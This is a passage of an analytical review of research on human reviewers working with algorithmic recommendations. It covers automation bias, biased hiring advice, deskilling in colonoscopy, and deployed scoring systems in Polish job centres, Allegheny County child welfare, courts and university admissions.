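An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to measuring both of the rates needed to judge whether review is worthwhile. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms apiece and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each scan, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and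 clinical reasoning, gives the results in the middle two columns below. The last column is calculated from those results with the break-even formula, *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*). A correct rating after a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, and an incorrect rating after a right suggestion counts as a false override.

| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even error rate |
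|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

By this count, the inexperienced radiologists would improve on the tool only if it was wrong in more than half of cases. For very experienced radiologists the threshold was 28 per cent, and they narrowly improved on the tool here because the researchers had set its error rate at 30 per cent. The calculation again counts all errors equally, although moving a harmless scan up one category is a much smaller mistake than missing a tumour.

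Experience more than doubled the rate at which reviewers caught wrong suggestions, but even the best group missed more than half of them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Anyone can check whether a payslip was misread, but discrimination is harder to detect in a single file. Two experiments on discrimination reached results that at first seem to conflict.

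*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) is the Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS cites. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay money or keep it. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model included gender and nationality in its inputs and strongly favoured men, and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" model left out those two inputs.

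Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made twelve choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair model and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. They told those receiving advice which kind of model it came from, and warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

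The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, but they did not obey both blindly. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, and choosing between two applicants at random would match the model's advice about half the time. In the European Commission's own early account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In a later account, the EU Policy Lab (2025) instead stressed that they followed both kinds equally.

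The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues is weak evidence of automation bias and better evidence that people use advice selectively. They conclude that the discriminatory model still shifted choices towards its recommendations, while people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. German and Italian professionals tended to favour applicants of their own nationality, and the fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Human review therefore failed to remove the discriminatory model's bias and reintroduced some discrimination when people used the fair model. A warning about the discriminatory model did not make people follow it less. The finding that staff put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness appears to come from the interviews and workshops, which involved 13 volunteers, so it deserves less weight than the experiment.

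People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Its 528 participants, whom the University of Washington (2025) does not describe as recruiters, picked job candidates with help from a simulated language model. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured white or non-white candidates.

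HR Dive reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched that bias, whichever group it favored. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants' decisions were only slightly less biased than the AI's.

The candidates' qualifications may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The American participants compared equally qualified people, so a recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and they could follow it without passing over a better candidate. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, had just written down which of these they cared about, and could earn more by choosing well. They were also told explicitly that the generic model took gender and nationality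 into account.

When two candidates are equally good, recommending either one is not a mistake. Discrimination between such candidates shows only in the pattern of many recommendations, so a recruiter comparing one pair of CVs cannot detect it, though an analyst with a month of results could see it immediately. This limits what case-by-case review can do about bias, however careful the reviewer is.

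### When people make too little use of good advice

Experiments with planted errors can detect only over-reliance, because ignoring the advice is always the right answer. In experiments where the advice is ordinary and mostly good, participants often rely on it too little.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists with and without AI predictions, and with and without patient context that the AI lacked. The context improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both can be based on the same image.

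These two mistakes can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction would justify raising this to 90 per cent if it were entirely new evidence. If she underweights the prediction, she might raise her estimate only to 65 per cent. But if the prediction is based on a shadow she has already taken into account, it adds little, and even 65 per cent could be too high. To use the advice well, she would need to know how far the prediction rests on evidence she hadn't considered, which she can't tell from a percentage alone.

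In an earlier version of the paper, published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI assistance. At the lender, this would mean letting the software decide some applications alone and sending the others to staff who never see its score.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also found that people benefited little from good advice. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either a language model and conventional resources or conventional resources alone, with an hour for up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The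 model working alone scored 16 points above the physicians who didn't have it. Access to the model therefore gave physicians at most about an eighth of the improvement they would have made by matching its score.

If people move part of the way towards any recommendation, whatever its quality, as the Greek teachers appear to have done, that would explain both why physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice and why these physicians neglected good advice. They would lose accuracy when the recommendation was wrong and miss much of the benefit when it was right. Telling reviewers to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

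Vaccaro and others found that combinations of a person and an AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone, which is a demanding standard. In Goh's trial, the assisted physicians did no worse than the unaided ones and may have done slightly better, but they did much worse than the model alone, so by that standard the combination failed. A hospital that could never let the model diagnose patients alone would reasonably compare assisted doctors with unaided ones instead.

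An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which Medical Economics summarises, applies the same reasoning to medicine. It argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also beats the two together. That is plausible for written cases, but in those the doctor and the model get the same text, so the doctor loses the reviewer's best advantage, which is having information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found their gains precisely where the radiologists knew more than the AI did. There are still few trials of language models, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence that they make clinicians more accurate in realistic settings "limited and mixed".

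### What laboratory tasks cannot show

The decisions in these experiments had little consequence. Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, and no pupil received the mark. The European recruiters earned about six euros on average. People may take more care when a patient could die, but they may also find it safer to agree with the software when their job is at risk, so it isn't obvious whether reviewers would catch more or fewer errors with real stakes.

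The error rates were also much higher than normal. Every mark that the teachers saw was wrong, as were half of the recommendations in the flawed set in Pakistan and 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions. Each radiologist met 12 errors in 40 scans. If 2 per cent of the lender's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 600 applications, or six days' work, to meet as many. Frequent errors give people more reason to become suspicious, so reviewers in an office might well catch fewer. However, researchers choose errors that are plausible enough to test people, while some real errors are absurd and so should be easier to catch.

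Most of the experiments also measure only part of what a firm needs to know. The teachers saw only wrong marks, so their results can't show how often they would have overridden a correct one (the false override rate). Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a tool could save a doctor half an hour without making diagnoses more accurate.

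The length of an experiment also matters. Over three months, a loan reviewer might learn where the software tends to fail, or she might become complacent. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes with their recommendations, which is too short for either to happen.

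## Studies of whether people's own judgement changes over time

Months of work with recommendations could change a reviewer in ways that an afternoon's experiment can't detect. People defer to a tool while they are using it, as the physicians in Pakistan did. Two further claims are that people carry a tool's errors into decisions they later make without it, and that using the tool makes them worse at the task in general, which is called deskilling.

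Suppose the lender's software wrongly marks down people who work night shifts, and a reviewer has to assess a night porter while the software is down. If she has only been deferring to the software, she will judge him fairly. If she has absorbed its error, she will refuse him, though she may still read payslips as well as before. If she has lost skill, she will make more mistakes with all kinds of applicants.

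### Errors that outlast the tool

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and participants only had to decide which colour was more common. Mostly dark meant "positive" for half the participants and "negative" for the rest. In the main version of the task, a simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly but always mislabelled the ten with 40 per cent dark cells. People working without the AI rarely misjudged those ten.

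In two of the experiments, the researchers later switched the AI off and had the same people continue. Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* with a group that never had AI help and a group that had read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of errors on the one kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

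| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | AI, then unaided | 35% | 18% |
| | Unaided throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | AI, then unaided | 37% | 33% |
| | Unaided, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | AI, then unaided | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning and AI, then unaided | 32% | 15% |
| | Unaided throughout | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the AI was removed, several times as often as people who had worked alone. They made few errors on the other kinds of picture, so they hadn't simply become careless. Doing the task unaided first didn't protect participants either. Their error rate rose from 7 per cent to 37 per cent when the AI was introduced, although Vicente and Matute had expected the early practice to help.

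Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why people kept making the AI's error after they stopped using it. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on a tool, or they may have learned a new rule from it. The second explanation fits the results better. The researchers included some pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. People who were only slow to readjust should have guessed at random. In the 2023 experiment with 199 people, those who had used the AI put 58 per cent of these pictures in the category that matched its error, while those who had worked alone put 43 per cent there. In the next experiment, the errors also did not detectably decline over 40 unaided pictures.

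The evidence that a warning helps is less solid. In one experiment in the 2026 paper, warned participants made clearly fewer errors across the whole task. In the experiment with the never-assisted group, warned participants didn't differ detectably from that group once the AI was off, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning protected them. But they didn't differ detectably from unwarned participants either. People who never saw the AI got 13 per cent of the mirror-image pictures wrong, so gaps of several points can arise without any AI.

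The larger doubt is whether the effect lasts. The 2023 paper describes a long-term influence, but the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, and participants in the 2026 experiment finished everything in about 13 minutes. They had also learned the rule for the diagnosis only moments before, whereas a loan officer with ten years' experience has much more judgement of her own to rely on. A case study by Kwong and others, cited by Vicente and Matute, offers a hint that experts can also adopt a tool's way of making decisions. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, and Kwong's team believes they had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

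### How a small bias grows

The simulated AI in those experiments had a large, fixed error. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) started with a tiny bias in people and followed it through a real machine-learning system. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on these answers responded "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

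The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In the extreme case, the answers are pure noise except that 53 per cent of them are "sad". A model that always guesses "sad" will match 53 per cent of these answers, while one that guesses "sad" 53 per cent of the time will match only about 50 per cent (0.53² + 0.47²), so training pushes the model towards always guessing "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on such answers, it called every group sad. When they used accurate answers with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Past lending decisions are probably most inconsistent for borderline applicants, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight bias against the self-employed most in those cases.

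A new group of 50 people then worked with the network. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The researchers analysed the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so simple copying cannot explain the result. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials with the network to 61 per cent in the last. There was no such rise among another 50 people who did the same task with answers from human participants instead of the network's.

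People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person drifted to 55 per cent, as did people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. In the dispute over the trial in Pakistan, critics said that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. In this task, the content of the answers accounted for some of the effect, but the AI label added to it.

In another experiment, with 100 participants, one group saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which drew white men 85 per cent of the time. This group picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32 per cent of trials before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

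Calling this a feedback loop goes slightly beyond the evidence. The bias passed from people to the network and then to other people, but nobody retrained the network on the new group's answers to see whether the bias grew again. A lender would complete the loop if its supplier trained the system on decisions that reviewers had confirmed. Glickman and Sharot also tested people while the network was still in use, and they say further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

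### The endoscopists in Poland

Neither pair of researchers tested skilled work over months. The best-known study to do so looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

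Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

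According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, once the centres had introduced AI, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Doctors who could choose might have kept the AI for difficult patients. But examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the introduction. The before-and-after comparison covers one autumn and one winter, so anything else that changed between them could have lowered the detection rate.

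The recorded differences in patients' age and sex do not explain the drop in adenoma detection after the introduction. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. The rate could therefore have fallen without any loss of skill if fewer older men had come in the winter. However, the raw figures give an odds ratio of 0.73, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction were 73 per cent of what they had been. Adjusting for age and sex lowers the ratio to 0.69, so these differences hid a little of the drop.

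Adjustment can't account for causes that affect a whole period. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. He points to workload, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI was in use, and hurried or tired doctors could miss more. The obvious check would be to compare these centres with similar ones that had no AI during the same months. If the detection rate had stayed at 28 per cent in the centres without AI while it fell in the others, season would be ruled out as the cause. Workload would be ruled out too if the centres without AI had become equally busy.

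Three months also seems a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill, and a change of habit is more plausible. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and others in which people's eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking polyps. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for the marker might search less widely without it, but could recover quickly once she noticed.

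### The trial in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether the loss persists. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists together performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They classed doctors who had already done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies as inexperienced.

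| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group was detectably better or worse after losing it. The 36.3 per cent overstates any lasting improvement, because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The odds ratio, which adjusts for who did each examination, shows almost no change.

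The Norwegian study found no deskilling, but it doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a lasting fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some disliked the tool, and a doctor who ignores a tool has little opportunity to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study 17 months longer by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas.

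The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients during the weeks studied, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade after the tool is withdrawn. That would reassure a lender that plans to cancel its software contract, but not one whose software suddenly fails, because its reviewers would have to judge applications unaided immediately after a period of constant use.

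A Japanese study by Okumura and others, which Pedersen and colleagues summarise, followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. Those already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and weaker ones didn't change. People can improve over three years for many other reasons, just as other factors could explain the decline in the Polish study.

### Answers, explanations and effort

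The way a tool helps its users may affect what they lose by relying on it. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot that offered instructions, answers or both. Those who got direct answers relied on it more. When it later gave wrong guidance, they did worse and failed to catch errors they should easily have seen.

This is evidence that deference grows with use. It doesn't show that people became worse at reasoning, because they still had the chatbot when it made its mistakes, and people who have stopped checking its answers may still be able to solve the problem themselves. Spatola would have had to take the chatbot away to test their skill. This finding is still worrying for a lender, because a score with a proposed result is a direct answer, and the lender's reviewers see a hundred of them a day.

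*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

Surveys are a good way to record things workers know that a laboratory can't measure, such as which tasks they no longer bother to check and why, but they can't show that workers' judgement has got worse. Someone who spends less effort on a routine email may be using her time sensibly. A single survey also can't establish whether confidence in AI makes people think less or whether people who dislike checking come to trust AI.

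People are also poor judges of how a tool affects them. Glickman and Sharot had participants estimate what share of a field of dots was moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm and from one that guessed about 25 points too high. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had changed their judgement equally. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but many followed it anyway. A reviewer may therefore sincerely believe that she still thinks for herself and be wrong.

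### Do skills disappear or change?

Some loss of skill may not matter if people gain other skills in exchange, as they already accept with calculators. Lee and colleagues' respondents said they put effort into checking the AI's output, fitting it into their work and supervising the task, rather than gathering material and writing the first draft. A reviewer who forgets how to work out affordability by hand may likewise have learned something else, such as that the software makes mistakes with payslips from one hospital.

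The comparison with calculators works when nobody needs the old skill any more. A reviewer still needs it, because she can only tell that a score is wrong by forming some view of what it should be. Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies here, because checking the software requires a skill that people no longer practise once the software does the scoring. None of these studies measured whether people who check a great deal keep that skill.

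A better argument for the optimists is that people can learn from the tools. In the experiment with the dots, people who worked with the accurate algorithm reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, a bigger improvement than with the biased algorithm or one that made random errors. They had to commit to an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so each of its answers gave them feedback on their own. In a colonoscopy, the marker appears while the doctor is still looking, which may take away her chance to find the polyp herself. That could be why the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI but kept no detectable benefit afterwards, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected a lasting one.

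People learned the biased algorithm's error just as effectively as they learned accuracy from the accurate one, so the value of this kind of learning depends on the quality of the tool. A lender could ask reviewers to write down a decision before seeing the score, and they might well learn from comparing the two. But if the software marked down night-shift workers, the reviewers would learn to do that too.

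### What a convincing study would need

The laboratory experiments have proper comparison groups but last only minutes, while the hospital studies last months or years but have no group that went without AI throughout. A convincing study would have a proper comparison group and run for years. A lender with forty branches, for example, could randomly choose twenty to get the software in January and have the other twenty wait two years. Every six months, all the reviewers would judge the same set of old applications without a score. The documents would contain planted errors so that the right answers are known.

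Reviewers with the software would be deskilled if they fell behind the others on every kind of application, and would have absorbed the software's errors if they fell behind only on the kinds it gets wrong. The lender should test some of them again a few months after taking the software away, to see whether the change lasts. It should also record workload in every branch. Regular tests would give reviewers some unaided practice, which could prevent the decline the lender is trying to detect, so some reviewers should take only the first and last tests.

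The study would need many reviewers, and having a few reviewers assess more applications each would be a poor substitute. In Norway, three of the six experienced endoscopists found polyps less often after the AI was removed, and three found them more often. With so few participants, one doctor's bad year can shift the average, however many patients she examines.

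## What records of deployed systems show about reviewers

The experiments described so far had little at stake, but a real decision may send an investigator to a family's home or keep a defendant in jail. Records of such decisions usually show how often reviewers overrode the software, but researchers need further evidence to tell how often the reviewers were right.

### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account from a group that monitors automated decisions, describes how job centres in almost 350 towns and cities used it. The system used 24 pieces of information about each person. Clerks collected eight at registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work, and most of the rest in an interview at a computer. The interview questions sounded open-ended,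 but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, which had 22 options for "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?"

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly, and profile II, which got most of the money, was for those who needed training or other support. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice job centres offered them little, so when a clerk confirmed profile III, the person would often get almost no help. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

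The designers meant the profile as advice, which the clerk could accept or refuse. Early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch indicate that clerks changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

The clerks' 99 per cent acceptance rate doesn't seem to have come from confidence in the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These are the views of offices, though, and individual clerks may have differed.

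The records don't show how many of the accepted profiles were wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in profile III. That criticism concerns the scoring rules, not how often clerks caught wrong profiles.

The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen another of the 22 answers during the interview, so that the software produced the profile she wanted and the records showed no override.

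Unemployed people had no right to challenge the result or ask for a human to reconsider it. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to send for investigation, in which a social worker visits the family. In August 2016, the county began showing call workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from public records, that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

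The county later discovered that wrong scores had appeared on the screen because some database queries had returned zero instead of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores, which no one could ethically test by experiment. Its data included the score each worker saw, the score recalculated from the correct data, the worker's decision and, for reports that the county investigated, whether the family then received services. The sample covered 11,802 reports up to December 2017 on which workers had a choice.

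The clearest result concerns scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of those with a score wrongly lowered by the fault for investigation, and around 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigated families with a wrongly lowered score received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range. This suggests that the workers had good reason to send these reports for investigation, having noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

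The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a mandatory flag, which means they got approval to dismiss about a third. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that were flagged only because of the fault. The lower rate may show that workers resisted wrong flags, but it could also be due to chance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, counts only 41 wrongly flagged reports in a slightly different sample. With so few, the 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

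The later paper also compares the wrongly flagged reports with unflagged reports of similar recalculated risk. Workers appear to have investigated the flagged reports more often, and those investigations appear to have led to services less often. The two papers are compatible, because wrong flags probably led workers to investigate some families needlessly, even if workers resisted those flags more often than correct ones.

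The fault also did not affect families at random, as Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge. A query that wrongly returns zero presumably matters most for a family with a long history, and such a family may be at higher risk for reasons the model doesn't measure. Workers might therefore have investigated some of these families even if they had seen the correct score. This makes it impossible to calculate precisely how often workers caught the errors. The evidence still counts against the idea that they followed the score blindly, because they would then have treated reports with the same displayed score alike.

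It helped that the workers had heard the call, could look up the family's history in a database that still held the correct information, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is a form of the worry about deskilling. The screen showed only the score, not the data behind it. If it had also shown "previous reports: 0", a worker might have spotted the fault, or she might have trusted the zero and not opened the database.

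Allegheny workers dismissed a third of flagged reports even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, while Polish clerks, who could refuse a profile without approval, hardly ever did. A formal right to override is therefore a poor guide to what staff will do. The two systems also differed in how much time and independent information staff had and in how they expected supervisors to react, but two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

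Administrative records also don't show how workers reasoned. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones, a difference that an average override rate would not show.

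### Did the call workers make decisions fairer?

Fogliato and colleagues calculated what share of reports the county would have investigated if it had investigated the same number in total but selected only those with the highest scores.

| Reports involving | Investigated before the tool | Investigated by workers with the tool | Investigated if the tool decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
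| No Black children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Children in poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Children in other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The gap between reports with and without Black children was 9 percentage points before the county had a tool. It would have been 15 points with the tool alone, but with the workers it was still 9. The workers prevented the tool from widening a gap that already existed in their own decisions, but they didn't reduce it. How large the gap should have been can't be determined from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated children were in danger.

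### Judges and risk scores

Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another offence or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Supporters of these scores expected large, lasting falls in the number of people in jail, partly because simulations had predicted them. Fogliato and colleagues report that studies of working courts have rarely found such falls, in large part because judges vary widely in how far they follow the recommendations based on the scores.

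*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most direct test, a randomised trial by Imai and others of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

Scores had more influence in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac studied their use in sentencing people convicted of serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as the designers had expected.

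Whether the judges' departures improved decisions depends partly on what a sentence is for. A young defendant may be more likely to reoffend and also less to blame. Leniency toward young defendants would be a mistake if the only aim were to prevent crime, but it might be the reason to have a judge if sentences should reflect blame.

The question is hard to answer even for decisions before trial, where the aim is narrower. If a judge departs from a score to release a defendant, researchers can observe what happens, but if the judge departs from it to keep the defendant in jail, they can only estimate what the defendant would have done if released. The lender has the same problem with refused applicants. The Virginia results give no sign that judges' departures produced the safety gains that had not come from using the scores.

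A reform in Kentucky set a default bail decision for each defendant according to the risk score. Lee and colleagues report Albright's finding that judges departed from the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues report from the same study that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

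A statewide override rate would not show either cause. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one racial group than for another. Reviewers' discretion can reduce or increase a tool's disparities, so a firm has to compare overrides by group and by direction. If a lender's reviewers approve applicants the tool refused more often in one group than in another, the total number of overrides could still look normal.

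Bushway and others studied sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained errors made by people. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges sentencing violent offences tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low and discount those that were mistakenly too high. The Greek teachers also corrected less of the error when the proposed mark was too lenient.

### The admissions experiment

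Lee and colleagues deliberately introduced random variation into the scores at a highly selective American university. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 estimating the applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests and wanted the scores to help busy officers decide where to direct their attention. Officers saw the score alongside essays, recommendation letters and other material, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

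The researchers built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of applicants and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw. If two applicants had the same pair of scores, say 5 and 8, the officers could therefore see a 5 for one and an 8 for the other. If the officers relied heavily on the score, the applicant shown as an 8 should have had a better chance.

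The displayed score had no detectable effect on admission. Among the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those shown with the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.1. Larger gaps between the scores didn't produce consistently larger effects, and the result was similar for applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10.

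Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out substantial sensitivity to the score. That is fair in absolute terms, but so few applicants got in that a small absolute effect could still be a large relative one. A rise of 1.1 points from a base of 4.0 would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment makes heavy reliance on the score unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to an individual applicant.

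The paper also lacks good evidence for treating the scores as meaningful inputs to the decisions. It relies on the fact that applicants with higher displayed scores got in more often. But the models predicted admission from much of the information that officers read, so strong applicants would tend to have high scores and get in even if no officer ever looked at the number. The experiment had no group of applicants without a score, so it couldn't test whether having one changed the decisions.

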